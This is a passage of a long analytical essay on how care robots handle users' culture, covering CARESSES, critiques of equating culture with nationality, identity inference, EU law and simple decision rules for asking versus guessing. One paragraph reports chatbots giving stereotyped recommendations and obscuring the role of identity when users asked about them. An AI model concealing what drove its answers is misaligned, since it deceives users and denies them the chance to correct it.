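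Such a trial would have to be much larger than the CARESSES trial, which only 23 people completed with a robot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra burden of one standard deviation, researchers would need about 32 people in each of the four combinations of resident and robot, or nearly 130 in all. They would need fewer if each resident used both robots in turn. They would also have to seek out untypical residents, because a random sample might contain very few.

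Newer software makes the test more useful. *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2024) presents a successor to CARESSES in which a language model writes sentences for the robot while stored knowledge guides the conversation. The new system takes account of age, gender and personality as well as culture. Nursing experts could read every prepared sentence before a resident heard it, but they cannot do that with sentences a model composes during the conversation.

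*Encoding Inequity* (2025) reports that language models described robot caregiving in simpler terms when the prompt mentioned disability or age, and that their answers clustered in ways that reinforced stereotypes. The study examined the models' descriptions, not how robots treated real residents, so it cannot replace a trial.

Nationality and language may also be poor guides to who is untypical. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, interviewees from two language regions raised much the same themes about using Pepper to care for older people, but their opinions ranged from clear rejection to acceptance for particular tasks. Some residents may not want to talk to any robot, and for them starting a conversation may be a bigger mistake than using the wrong greeting.

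The Genoa group could begin without a new trial by returning to its questionnaire answers from Italians and Germans. It could sort the respondents by how well the national description fitted them and count the software's wrong guesses about each. This would show how many more corrections an untypical Italian has to make than a typical one, though it would not measure offence.

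## The proposal to stop equating culture with nationality

The CARESSES trial accepted only residents who identified mainly with one of three cultures, and some people could not truthfully do so. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2022), in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, describe someone who grew up in Los Angeles with one parent from Vancouver and the other from Oaxaca in Mexico. A robot that chose American, Canadian or Mexican customs for this person would be wrong about part of their life. Ornelas and colleagues belong to a small group of critics who think roboticists should stop treating culture as a property of countries.

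### How far robotics relies on countries

*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed two decades of experiments on culture and social robots. All 50 studies it analysed treated culture as national culture, and the critics often cite this figure. But the review deliberately focused on national culture, so it can't show how common other approaches are.

The Genoa group, which led CARESSES, has since made a broader search, looking in two databases for papers that combined a phrase such as "cultural values" or "cross-cultural study" with robots, technology or artificial intelligence. This produced more than 4,300 records, and the group added the first 200 results from Google Scholar. Screening titles and abstracts left 588 papers. Two researchers assessed them independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 95 papers from 2007 to 2023. In these papers,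 experimenters most often used participants' country of origin to stand for their culture, though some used religion, Hofstede's categories or whole continents.

Even this search probably favoured comparisons between countries, because researchers tend to call these "cross-cultural studies". The group also excluded papers about traits that seemed more individual than cultural, which may have removed some of the best evidence on within-group variation.

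The Genoa group defends using nationality as a convenience, not as a theory of culture. Experimenters can easily record it, and another laboratory can repeat a comparison between the same two countries. Countries also have their own schools, laws and media, which influence what people expect of robots.

Some of the 95 papers show the limits of using nationality as a convenient stand-in for culture. Korn and colleagues surveyed people in Germany and several Arab countries, and found that Egyptians' views of social robots were closer to the Germans' than to those of other Arabs. Lugrin and colleagues expected Japanese and German students to prefer a robot with the manners of their own culture, but found no significant difference. The Japanese students were attending a spring school in Germany and may have grown used to German manners.

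Ornelas and colleagues add that nationality mixes culture with economics and politics. If people in one country dislike robots more than people in another, they may simply be more afraid of losing their jobs. A care robot that treated this dislike as a custom would be especially likely to misjudge a retired user, who has no job to lose. Mansouri and Taylor relay another criticism, that most participants in such experiments are university students. Students are a poor guide to the customs of 84-year-olds in their own country.

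### People whom a national description misses

Ornelas and colleagues argue that behaviour is easier to describe in small groups than in nations. They use England as an example. It has a national culture, but Manchester's culture differs from that of Leeds or Bristol, and within Manchester the supporters of United and City have their own norms and chants. Similarly, Americans commonly greet one another with a handshake, but a national rule would miss that some handshakes turn into an embrace or a pat on the shoulder.

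A robot would often choose better defaults if it sorted people into smaller groups. If the care home's robot had classed Mr Sen as a Bengali, not just as a Hindu, it would probably have offered him fish. However, members of a subculture also differ from one another. Some Bengalis are vegetarians, and the robot would have misjudged them.

Dividing people into smaller groups also leaves less information about each group. Suppose researchers can conduct 1,000 interviews and want to estimate how common a habit is, when half of every group has it. With five countries, they have 200 interviews for each, and their estimates will usually fall between 43 and 57 per cent. With 100 subcultures, they have ten for each, and an estimate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

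The critics' ethical objection concerns refugees and stateless people. Ornelas and colleagues expect robots to work in transit hubs and immigration offices, where many users may have no settled nationality. A robot that looked up customs by nationality would treat a stateless person as having no culture. Its designers would also let governments decide whose culture counted, since a person may be stateless because of a war or a border policy. If the robot instead applied the host country's customs to everyone, it would press newcomers to abandon their own.

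This objection applies fully to robots like the one Hussain and colleagues designed for conferences, which looks up a visitor's nationality in a database. It applies less to CARESSES, whose trial asked residents which culture they identified with. The designers of such a robot could add an entry for Palestinians, whatever passports they hold. But somebody would have to pay for the research behind each entry, and small displaced groups would probably be the last to get one.

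### Culture as something people and robots make together

In 2014, Šabanović, Bennett and Lee proposed "culturally robust" robots. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri explain in *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is* that the idea rests on co-construction, in which culture and technology shape each other. Suppose a robot in a care home invites everyone to tea at four. After a year, tea at four may have become a custom there, in which case the robot has made earlier descriptions of the home's customs out of date.

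Mansouri (2020), in *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?*, argues that roboticists who speak of culture as flexible and dynamic assume without justification that existing methods can capture it. Mansouri works in knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with how programs store facts and draw conclusions from them. After examining two methods used in intelligent robots, she concludes that current methods are inadequate and calls for a critical revision of their use in social robotics.

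The way a robot stores cultural knowledge can limit what it knows, as a later project shows. CSSR4Africa's *Cultural Knowledge Ontology & Knowledge Base* (2024) describes a store of cultural knowledge for robots, with a culture-specific layer like the one in CARESSES. Its makers began with a longer set of questions about culture and kept 39, with their answers. They dropped some of the others because the questions matched no entry in the ontology. This was reasonable, since a program can't use an answer it can't store, but it meant that the ontology's categories determined which cultural knowledge the robot could have. The makers could add categories, but only to cover gaps that somebody had noticed.

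Ornelas and colleagues want to change what roboticists look for. They call culture an *emergent* phenomenon, meaning one that arises from the interactions of many parts and can't be described by describing each part alone. A flock of birds, for example, moves as a unit although no bird leads it. They argue that a culture is similarly a product of people's repeated attempts to coordinate, rather than a set of rules imposed on them.

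The proposal's simplest example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. One is from Australia, where traffic keeps left, and the other is from Mexico, where it keeps right. Each steps to the side they would use at home, and they bump into each other. They try again, using what they learned from the failed attempt. After enough such encounters, people who share a corridor develop a way of passing without anyone setting a rule. Likewise, a German who moves to Osaka can learn to greet people properly by practising with them, without studying the history of Japan.

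The theory draws on three lines of research. According to embodied cognition, people learn through what their bodies can do. In one experiment, three-month-old babies paid attention to an adult's goal in reaching for an object only after they had learned to grasp objects themselves. In ecological psychology, people are thought to perceive their surroundings as opportunities for action, called *affordances*. A student entering a classroom sees twenty chairs to choose from, but the same person returning as the teacher sees the one chair that faces the others. Dynamical systems theory provides equations for how separate things come to coordinate, such as two people adjusting their voices to each other in a noisy room.

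Ornelas and colleagues apply this to an imaginary robot that lends books in the public library in Umeå, in northern Sweden. They say that under current practice, engineers might program it to keep as far away as possible when handing over a book, to suit a stereotype of Swedes as unsociable. They would rather have it learn from each handover. The robot would need to recognise what the situation allows, for example that two heavy books take two arms, and to follow the path of the borrower's arm as well as its own. It would not assume that borrowers were Swedish, which is sensible in a library with books in many languages. Over time, the robot and the borrowers would establish the library's own way of handing over a book. Ten such robots, each in a different part of one town, would probably develop different habits.

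### What the robot does on its first day

When the library opens, the robot has to hold the first book at some height and some distance from the borrower. Its engineers must have set these values, probably from their own habits unless they studied the library first. Ornelas and colleagues leave the choice of learning method to later work, but any method would need a starting point. The people in their examples also start with habits, and they succeed by changing them. The Australian and the Mexican each bring a habit to the corridor, and the German arrives in Osaka with German manners.

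Tuyen and colleagues, whose paper is among the 95, built a system that comes fairly close to what the critics want. It observes a user's emotional gestures over a long period, groups similar ones together, and treats the most habitual group as the appropriate behaviour. It then converts these gestures into movements for a Pepper robot. The people who had demonstrated the gestures found the robot's versions acceptable, and others from the same cultural background could recognise the emotions. This shows that a robot can learn manners without a table of national customs. But it cannot identify a habit until the user has repeated it, so the method is of little use at first with a new resident.

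A robot can also reasonably learn from mistakes in a corridor, where a mistake means a bump, but it should not have to serve a resident pork to learn that their religion forbids it. It could ask about food instead, but it would ask better questions if it already had the information that some religions forbid certain meats. For diet, medicine and touch, a robot therefore needs some knowledge of customs before it interacts with the user, even if it assumes nothing about which customs the user follows.

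Learning from interaction can also create new stereotypes. Suppose 90 of the library's first 100 borrowers like to take a book quickly with one hand, and ten prefer a slower exchange with both hands and a nod. A robot that adapts to its borrowers as a group will use the quick exchange with all of them, including those ten whenever they return. Trovato's greeting robot had the same fault when it learned one set of rules for all Germans. A rule learned in a single library will fit more of its users than a rule for a whole country, but the robot would still need a separate memory for each borrower.

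### Whether robotics needs the word "culture"

Mansouri and Taylor decide against dropping the word "culture" from robotics, even though it is hard to define. They borrow the idea of a *fragmented* concept from the philosophy of science, meaning a concept with several definitions that are useful for different purposes within the same discipline. One of their examples is hardness. Engineers can measure the hardness of a metal by how shallow a dent it takes under a known pressure. Rubber springs back and keeps no dent, so the same test would make it seem harder than metal, and engineers measure its hardness in another way.

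Mansouri and Taylor draw on a survey that groups more than 300 definitions of culture into seven themes, and they match three of the themes to different robots. For a robot that gives directions in a shopping centre, the useful definition may be culture as a pattern of behaviour, such as how close people stand. A factory robot that works beside the same people for years needs to treat culture as a process, because the team will develop its own ways of passing tools. For a robot that dances in a public square, culture is mainly a product, such as music or popular art.

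Mansouri and Taylor think fixed cultural patterns suit robots in brief encounters, where no relationship has time to develop. They cite Eresha and colleagues, who used Hofstede's individualism scores to recommend that a robot stand closer to an Arab than to a German. Mansouri and Taylor have reservations about the scores and urge caution with any such generalisation. But a brief encounter also gives the user the least chance to correct the robot. A customer who finds it too close will take the directions and leave. Designers of robots for brief encounters therefore need better evidence for their patterns than designers of companion robots do.

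A care robot's first meeting with a resident is as brief as one in a shopping centre, but the robot may then spend years in the same home. It therefore needs cultural patterns to guide it on the first morning and a way to replace them afterwards.

Chemists abandoned the concept of phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to explain burning, because the theory behind it was too inaccurate to repair. Mansouri and Taylor examine two arguments for abandoning the concept of culture too. The first is that people who use the word in different senses will misunderstand each other. They reply that the field is too young for anyone to know how much confusion the word will cause. The second is that dropping the concept would end the habit of equating culture with nationality. They answer that roboticists should confront that habit directly. This seems right, since an engineer could still sort users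 by nationality under the heading of "social preferences".

Mansouri and Taylor keep the word "culture" because it marks out problems on which engineers need help from anthropologists, philosophers and others who have long studied culture. That is a good reason to keep it in the name of a research field, but it gives little guidance to somebody programming a robot. They concede that in robots for older people, the word adds nothing to the service and merely stands for putting patterns of behaviour into the program. A programmer would do better to record the particular pattern, such as "greets the oldest person first", along with where and among whom somebody observed it.

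### When a default is a heuristic and when it is a bias

Bruno and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a person's cultural background can "drive and speed up" a robot's discovery of that person's habits. The Genoa group has since developed this into a reply to the critics. It distinguishes culture as a *heuristic*, a rule for acting with little time or information, from culture as a *bias*, a rule the robot applies rigidly. If an activity is widespread in the user's culture, the robot gains a slight advantage by suggesting it first. If the user isn't interested, the robot changes its assumption and suggests something else.

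Like its critics, the Genoa group holds that cultures exist only through individuals who see themselves as members, and that people may belong to groups defined by religion, occupation or politics as well as by nation. The two sides still disagree about whether a robot may start from a stored generalisation. In the critics' own examples everybody starts from a habit, so those examples give no good reason to say that a robot may never do so.

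The Genoa group uses a passage from Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose* to explain how a general idea gives way to particular knowledge. A man sees a shape in the distance and can say only that it is a body of some size. As he gets closer he sees that it is an animal, then that it is a horse, and finally which horse it is. The comparison makes cultural defaults look better than they are, because each of the man's descriptions is vague but true, and remains true when he adds the next one. "Mr Sen is a Hindu, so he is vegetarian" is specific and false. The robot has to discard it after getting to know him, and by then it has already given him the wrong lunch. A default more like the man's first description would be "Mr Sen may have rules about food", which is vague enough to be safe and still gives the robot a reason to ask.

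The Genoa group also suggests that culture guides people mainly when a task reminds them of it, an inference it draws from two studies. Vannucci and colleagues had Japanese and Italian participants put Lego bricks in a box alongside a robot, and found no cultural difference in how they adapted to its speed. Diana and colleagues found that Japanese participants reported warmer attitudes to robots than Dutch participants did in a questionnaire, but an indirect test showed no such difference. Two failures to find a difference are weak evidence for such a general claim. The practical advice is still sound, because a robot that uses cultural defaults only for greetings, food or conversation has fewer opportunities to stereotype people than one that uses them for everything.

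Whether a default works as a heuristic or a bias also depends on a number that designers rarely discuss, which is how much evidence from the user it takes to outweigh the default. Suppose 70 per cent of a group enjoy singing, and a robot invites a new resident to sing as long as its estimate that she will enjoy it is at least one half. One simple way to revise the estimate after she has refused k times is

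estimate = (0.7 × n) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of the user's own responses that the default counts as. If n is 2, a single refusal lowers the estimate to 1.4 / 3, or 0.47, and the robot stops asking. If n is 20, the estimate is still exactly 0.5 after eight refusals, and the robot stops only after a ninth. Both robots start with an estimate of 0.7, so the stored probability doesn't show which one would stop asking sooner.

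A designer who has surveyed 2,000 people should not set n at 2,000, because a large survey makes the robot more certain about the group but not about this resident. If people either enjoy singing or don't, n should be very small. A larger n makes sense only if members of the group are much alike and each of them varies from day to day, for example if nearly all of them feel like singing on about 70 per cent of afternoons.

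The CARESSES robot would replace a default after one clear answer to a question, but not after unhappy reactions to a greeting, however many there were. The Genoa group acknowledges a warning by Williams that robots which represent people's identities may perpetuate prejudice, but considers the danger easy to avoid if the robot can correct its choices during the interaction. "Easy" is too strong, given the group's own experience. A robot can correct a default about words only if it understands speech, and one about touch or distance only if it notices when somebody stiffens or steps back. A robot that can't notice these reactions shouldn't have a default about touch at all.

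The critics' idea that culture is local could also improve the heuristic. A care home's robot could count how many residents had rejected each default. If six of the home's eight Indian residents had declined Bollywood films, staff could remove that default there without waiting for a revised description of India.

### Studying one place instead of a country

Designers can also observe or consult the people a robot will serve before they build it. Rehm, whose beer-garden program had sorted its users into eight national cultures, later did this. According to Mansouri and Taylor, he and his colleagues used ethnography, the close study of how people live in a particular place, to design robots for the Danish care system. Mansouri and Taylor say this approach provided a personalised service suited to its setting, and they count the work among the few projects that treat culture as something people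 develop together.

With the CARESSES guideline on singing, it was hard to tell a national custom from a home's timetable. Ethnography for a single home avoids this difficulty, because a robot built for that home has to fit its routine either way. The question returns only if someone installs the same robot elsewhere. However, each new home needs its own study, which makes the approach expensive, and the robot still has to be able to learn that a particular resident dislikes the home's usual routine.

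In co-design, future users help decide what the robot is for. Fraune and colleagues held workshops in the United States and Japan in which participants imagined robots to relieve older people's isolation. The American groups mostly saw the robot as a tool for reaching other people, and proposed telepresence robots, which let someone join a gathering remotely, and AI that would encourage social skills. The Japanese groups proposed robots that would be companions themselves. A designer who had started with greetings and speaking distance would have missed this more basic difference.

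The workshops produced untested ideas, and people who design together tend to converge, so the groups may have differed more than their members did. Fraune and colleagues also sorted participants by country, as the critics complain that most researchers do. If a manufacturer responded by selling only telepresence robots in the United States and only companion robots in Japan, it would turn the results into another national default. An American widower who wanted company from the robot itself would be unable to buy a companion robot, even though the manufacturer already made them.

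## Asking people about their culture or guessing it from appearance, name or language

In one of the scripts that nursing experts wrote for the CARESSES project, an older woman greets her robot, Pepper. Pepper says hello, recognises that she is wearing a sari, and then makes a namaste. It asks for her full name, Purnima Chakrabarti, and calls her Purnima. She goes quiet and looks annoyed. The robot notices, addresses her as "Auntie", makes another namaste with a slight bow, and apologises.

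Bruno and colleagues explain that the robot infers from Mrs Chakrabarti's clothes that she is Indian and chooses its greeting accordingly. They also note that people in India consider it offensive to call older people by their first names. So the robot uses its guess when greeting her but ignores it when using her name. The experts probably wanted to show a robot recovering from a mistake. But the robot asks her name and never asks what she would like to be called, and "Auntie" is another guess. Mrs Christou's robot at least phrases its guess about her name as a question.

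The inference from the sari to the namaste has two steps, and either can fail. Women also wear saris in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal, and some Indian women who wear them are Muslims or Christians and may prefer another greeting. Suppose 80 per cent of the women who wear saris in a care home are Indian, 80 per cent of those would welcome a namaste, and so would 30 per cent of the other sari wearers. The chance that a woman in a sari would welcome one is then

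0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

The robot would be wrong about three women in ten.

Mrs Chakrabarti had already given the robot more direct evidence by greeting it first with "Hello". In the same paper, Bruno and colleagues imagine an American health worker whose Tibetan patient greets her by sticking out his tongue. She might copy the gesture and then ask what it means to him. Pepper likewise copied Mrs Chakrabarti's hello, without having to guess where she came from. The robot could have left out the namaste until it had learned more about her. But a robot can copy a greeting only if the user acts first, and Mrs Chakrabarti may have chosen "Hello" just because she expected a robot to understand English.

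### Whether robots should identify people at all

Tom Williams, a roboticist at the Colorado School of Mines, doubts that robots should make this kind of inference. Williams (2023) asks whether robots can and should represent, recognise or reason about identity characteristics such as age, gender and cultural background, especially race. A robot represents an identity by having a category such as "Indian", recognises it by putting somebody in that category, and reasons about it by drawing conclusions from that. Pepper does all three with Mrs Chakrabarti before she has said her name.

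Williams accepts that roboticists have good reasons for wanting robots to do this, but he thinks three sets of concerns outweigh those reasons. He calls the concerns ontological, perceptual and deployment-oriented. Roughly, they are about what the categories are, how a robot detects them, and what happens when people use the robot.

Williams stresses that identity characteristics change over time and from place to place. To illustrate this ontological concern, suppose Mrs Chakrabarti was born in Dhaka in 1940, moved to Calcutta in 1947 and came to England in 1965. Dhaka was in British India when she was born, then in Pakistan, and is now in Bangladesh. A robot with only one box for her nationality or culture has no correct entry for it.

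A camera can detect a sari but not what it means to the woman wearing it, who may wear one every day or only for her granddaughter's wedding. Once a system is deployed, a list of Hindu residents would help the kitchen plan its menus, but it would also help anyone who wanted to harass them, and a more accurate list would be more dangerous. Asking residents about their religion avoids guessing from appearance, but the list could still be used to harass them.

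One objection to Williams is that a robot that can't take account of race will ignore how race affects people's lives. Williams (2022) had already considered this danger of "colorblindness" in an argument about race alone, and concluded that the other concerns were more serious. Bryant and Howard (2024) report in *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions* that he acknowledges people might accuse such a robot of racism.

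The objection is stronger for culture, because a robot that ignores culture tends to follow the majority's customs with everybody. But a robot can often meet a cultural need without storing an identity. For lunch, "eats no beef" is more useful than "Hindu", and it gives the robot no reason to suggest Bollywood films. The robot loses the initial guess that a group default would have provided, but that matters little if it can get the same information with one question.

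Williams also asks whether robots should be able to understand or produce descriptions of people at all. A general ban seems too strict. If a nurse tells the robot to take a cup of tea to the woman in the sari, the robot has to recognise the sari, but it doesn't need to conclude anything else about the woman.

Williams's later work explains his wariness. His book *Degrees of Freedom* (2025) uses a framework from Black feminist thought that divides power into four kinds. Interpersonal power works through everyday interaction, cultural power through norms and stereotypes, disciplinary power through rules and surveillance, and structural power through laws and institutions. In a June 2025 interview about the book on the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, he said that robotics researchers who study social power have looked almost entirely at the interpersonal kind, such as whether a robot can persuade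 someone to do something. He thinks they have neglected how a robot's way of perceiving people can reinforce "logics of race and of surveillance".

One of his examples is a robot that taught English in South Korean classrooms. It displayed a white woman's face, and the children were told that it worked by itself. Most of its operators were actually women in the Philippines, whose facial expressions the system transferred to the white face. The designers' assumption about what an English teacher should look like hid the people who were teaching, and the children could not correct it because they did not know about the operators.

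### Noticing a sari without drawing conclusions

Bryant and Howard look for answers to Williams's question that stop short of a complete ban. Their four options concern robots that read facial expressions, but they also work for culture. A robot could make no such inferences. It could perceive only visible cues, such as a smile, without concluding that the person is happy. It could make inferences only with the user's explicit consent, which she might give for a therapy session and refuse elsewhere. Or experts could decide in advance in which settings an inference is appropriate, though Bryant and Howard regard this as more of an aspiration than something robots can do now.

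They rate each option for invasion of privacy, algorithmic bias, misuse of data and mismanaged consent. Making no inferences gets the best rating on all four. However, every risk they list comes from perceiving people, and they don't rate the harm of serving someone badly because the robot knows too little. A care home that used only these ratings would choose a robot that makes no inferences, even if it brought everyone beef stew. Explicit consent rates well except on bias, where its risk is medium. This is right, because a person's permission to guess their culture doesn't make the guess more accurate.

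Even a robot restricted to visible cues can end up classifying users by identity, because those cues can act as identity labels. *Inclusion in Assistive Haircare Robotics* (2024) argues that robots that comb and style hair can't avoid some classification of this sort, because they have to perceive the physical properties of the user's hair, which may indicate the user's identity. Still, the robot can choose a comb for tightly coiled hair without recording anybody's race. The paper recommends that users be able to tell the robot clearly what they want.

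The same paper suggests that a haircare robot should recognise and refuse offensive requests, such as a hairstyle that would be cultural appropriation. But to refuse someone cornrows on those grounds, the robot would have to decide that she is not Black, probably by guessing from her skin and hair. A wrong guess would deny a light-skinned Black woman a hairstyle from her own community, and asking her to confirm her race first would hardly be better. It would be wiser to leave that judgement to people.

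### What chatbots infer from a name

A robot that runs on a language model may guess a user's culture even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers have studied this mostly in chatbots. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave language models common requests for suggestions with a user's name included, and measured how much the answers presumed a particular culture. They found strong presumptions for names from many cultures. A chatbot can get a name from what the user types, from a document such as a CV, or from information stored during an earlier conversation. A care robot would normally have its user's name from the first day.

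*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared users who stated their identity with users who revealed it only through indirect cues. The study covered four American racial groups and several popular chatbots of the time. The chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations in both cases. The effect of identity was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the effect was large. When users asked about the recommendations, the chatbots' answers obscured the influence of identity.

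A chatbot should treat a culture that a user mentions differently from one it guesses from her name. A user who says she is Indian when she asks for a recipe may well want an Indian one. But a user named Chakrabarti who just asks for a recipe hasn't brought up her culture, and although the surname is common among Bengali Hindus, she may have acquired it by marriage. If the chatbot hides the reason for its suggestion, she can't correct it. Grundy, by contrast, could trace a failed suggestion back to the assumption behind it.

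Later research suggests that one cue is not enough to test for such guesses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that a researcher's conclusion can depend on how the test signals the user's identity. A chatbot might therefore pass a test based on names and fail one based on another cue. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines the topics users choose to talk about, a cue that remains even when their names are deleted. In the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, stereotyped topics sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. A designer should therefore test a robot with all the cues it will receive in use, including clothes, accent and conversation.

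Language is a good cue for some purposes but not others. If Mrs Chakrabarti speaks Bengali to the robot, it should probably answer in Bengali, because the cue and the decision are both about language. But it should not infer from her Bengali that she is Hindu, since most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, where about nine in ten people are Muslim.

Even a correct guess may not help a language model much. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites a study by Bulté and Terryn in which prompts about culture brought models' answers to value surveys only slightly closer to those of real people. It also cites evidence that simple role-play instructions may not be enough to make a model culturally sensitive. So a robot may gain little by asking Mrs Chakrabarti for her nationality and passing the word "Indian" to a language model, but it can directly follow a request such as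 "call me Mrs Chakrabarti".

### What European law forbids

Bryant and Howard point out that the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act set strict requirements for privacy and consent. The Act also includes a ban directly relevant to robots that guess users' personal traits. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that use biometric data to sort individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It makes exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. The Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images.

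A robot that estimated a visitor's race or religion from their face would fall under this ban. The ban does not list nationality or culture, but a designer would be unwise to rely on that, because a program that classifies faces as "Indian" is hard to distinguish from one that infers race. The ban does not apply in England, where most of the CARESSES trial took place.

The ban also does not apply to a chatbot that infers religion from the name "Chakrabarti", because a name is not a bodily or behavioural characteristic. The European Commission's guidelines likewise exclude clothes and accessories, such as scarves and crosses. So Pepper's inference from the sari would probably be lawful under this provision, though the same inference from Mrs Chakrabarti's face might not be. The distinction makes sense as a limit on surveillance, because people can change their clothes more easily than their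 faces, but it does little to help a woman who resents the conclusion regardless of the cue.

The ban does not apply if a user tells the robot her religion, because the robot has not inferred it from biometric data. But data protection law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using information that reveals ethnic origin or religious belief. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes information that reveals such facts indirectly. A record that somebody eats only halal meat could therefore count, so a care home that replaces "Muslim" with a list of foods may still need consent or another legal ground.

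The AI Act also limits how a robot can detect its mistakes, because it bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is a workplace for its staff, so a robot that monitors residents' faces for signs of annoyance would have to avoid monitoring the nurses' faces in this way.

### When a question is worth asking

The law leaves designers to decide when a robot should ask and when it may act on a default. A simple rule is to ask when

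p × h > b

Here p is the chance that the default is wrong for this user, h is the harm if it is wrong, and b is the burden of asking the question. The numbers below are invented, with b set to 1 for one ordinary question.

For the namaste, the chance of a mistake was 0.3. If an unwanted namaste is twice as bad as having to answer a question, the expected harm is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This is less than 1, the harm of having to answer a question, so the robot may greet her without asking. The result is different if the robot is about to serve a dish that the user's religion may forbid. If the chance that the dish is forbidden is only 0.05, but eating it would be 100 times as bad as answering a question, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The robot should therefore ask, even though its default is much more likely to be right than it was for the greeting.

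The decision about food would change only if the harm were below 20, while the decision about the greeting would change if the harm were above 3.3. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so a designer should have more confidence in a rule about food than in one about greetings.

First names are an intermediate case. If 40 per cent of older residents would mind a robot using their first name, and the offence is three times as bad as being asked, then using it without asking has an expected harm 1.2 times that of asking. Pepper should have asked Mrs Chakrabarti what to call her, and it would have been right to ask an English resident too.

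Repeated meetings can make asking better than guessing. A robot at an airport greets a traveller once, so the expected harm of guessing stays at 0.6. A care robot greets the same resident every morning, and if it never corrects a wrong guess, the expected harm reaches 1.2 by the second morning, which is more than the burden of a single question. A robot that stays with its users should therefore ask about many things that a robot in a public place can reasonably guess.

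The rule covers only two options, asking and acting on the default, but sometimes a third is safer than either. If a new resident is asleep when the kitchen needs to know what they can eat, the kitchen can prepare a dish that none of the resident's likely religions forbids.

### Questions that offend and answers that mislead

The same question can burden some people more than others. If Mrs Chakrabarti has lived in England since 1965, strangers have probably asked her many times where she is really from, and "Are you Indian?" may suggest to her that she is still a visitor. For her the burden might be 3 instead of 1. The question about food would still be worth asking, since 5 is more than 3, but the robot can get the information it needs without mentioning her origins by asking, "Is there anything you don't eat?"

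If the robot asks about food only when somebody looks foreign, the question singles people out, and the robot will miss the dietary needs of an Englishwoman who has converted to Islam. Asking everybody takes more time but avoids both problems. The CARESSES designers already had some rules that applied to everybody. In the guidelines that Sgorbissa and colleagues describe, the robot says "May I come in?" before it enters a bedroom, whatever the resident's culture.

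A question can also contain the assumption it is supposed to check. One guideline has the robot ask Indian users, "What is your favourite Hindi movie?" A user who prefers Westerns has to correct the assumption before she can answer. Turning a guess into a yes-or-no question, as Mrs Christou's robot did with "Kyria Maria", is a reasonable compromise because the answer is easy to give and easy for speech software to process. But the question reveals what the robot has assumed, and a polite person may agree to a form of address she doesn't like. Asking "What would you like me to call you?" doesn't reveal an assumption, but it is harder to answer for someone who has difficulty speaking.

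A question is worth less if it uncovers only some of the robot's mistakes. If half the people for whom the dish is forbidden would say nothing to avoid causing trouble, the benefit of asking falls from 5 to 2.5, which still justifies the question. For milder harms, a question that people answer out of politeness may not be worth the interruption, and the robot would do better to offer a real choice between two dishes.

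Answers can be incomplete even when they are sincere. Somebody who says she is vegetarian may eat eggs, or may give up certain foods only on fast days. Robots can also read too much into an answer. Sgorbissa and colleagues give the example of a robot that suggests a Bollywood film to an Indian user, who responds without enthusiasm. The robot might infer that she doesn't much like films, and so bring them up less often. If she is really a Clint Eastwood fan, the robot has made a second wrong guess after assuming that an Indian user would like Bollywood, and it will have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

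A more serious defect is that the rule is based on the average user and ignores how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a robot has ten minor defaults like the greeting, each with a 0.3 chance of being wrong and a harm of 2 if it is. None of them justifies a question on its own. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each resident suffers about three, for a total harm of 6. But if the same 30 per cent of residents differ from the group in every respect, each of them suffers all ten, for a total of 20, and the others suffer none. The average is 6 in both cases, so the rule gives the same result.

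A robot can reduce this problem by updating p for each person. Once one default has proved wrong for Mrs Chakrabarti, the others are more likely to be wrong too. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected harm of the next default is 1.2, and the robot should start asking her. It has learned only to rely less on group defaults for her, so it should not look for another nationality that fits her better, as the CARESSES network might.

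This works only if the robot detects its first mistake. In the script, Pepper did so because its software correctly read the annoyance on Mrs Chakrabarti's face. Bryant and Howard cite evidence that commercial systems for recognising facial expressions have performed unevenly across races and ages, and warn that cultural differences in how people show emotion add to the difficulty. The robot may therefore be most likely to miss the displeasure of the residents for whom its defaults are most often wrong. A button on its tablet marked "Please don't do that again" would be less elegant than reading faces, but more dependable for anyone able to use it.

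Even a complete answer can go out of date. Some Bengali Hindu families still follow an old custom in which widows give up fish and meat. If Mrs Chakrabarti told the robot about her favourite fish curry while her husband was alive, then after his death the robot should neither offer it because of that answer nor assume that she has stopped eating fish.

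## Robots run by language models

If a nurse thought the CARESSES robot overestimated how many Hindus are vegetarian, she could find the entry, ask where the number came from and have someone lower it. A language model has no such entry. It contains billions of numbers, which its makers adjust during training until it predicts text well, and no single number stands for vegetarianism. To find out what assumptions about Hindus are built into the model, the nurse would have to prompt it and study its answers, which may change with the wording of the prompts.

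A language model has information about far more groups than any project could cover by hand. It will describe Palestinians in Britain or Bengali widows without anyone paying for a study, but no expert has checked the descriptions.

### A robot that chose a "criminal"

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of such a robot, focused on race and gender. The robot was a simulated arm that used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions. In each trial the arm had two blocks in front of it, each covered with photographs of one person's face, and received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The photographs showed 597 people who had classified their own race and sex. The researchers used 62 commands and ran 1.3 million trials.

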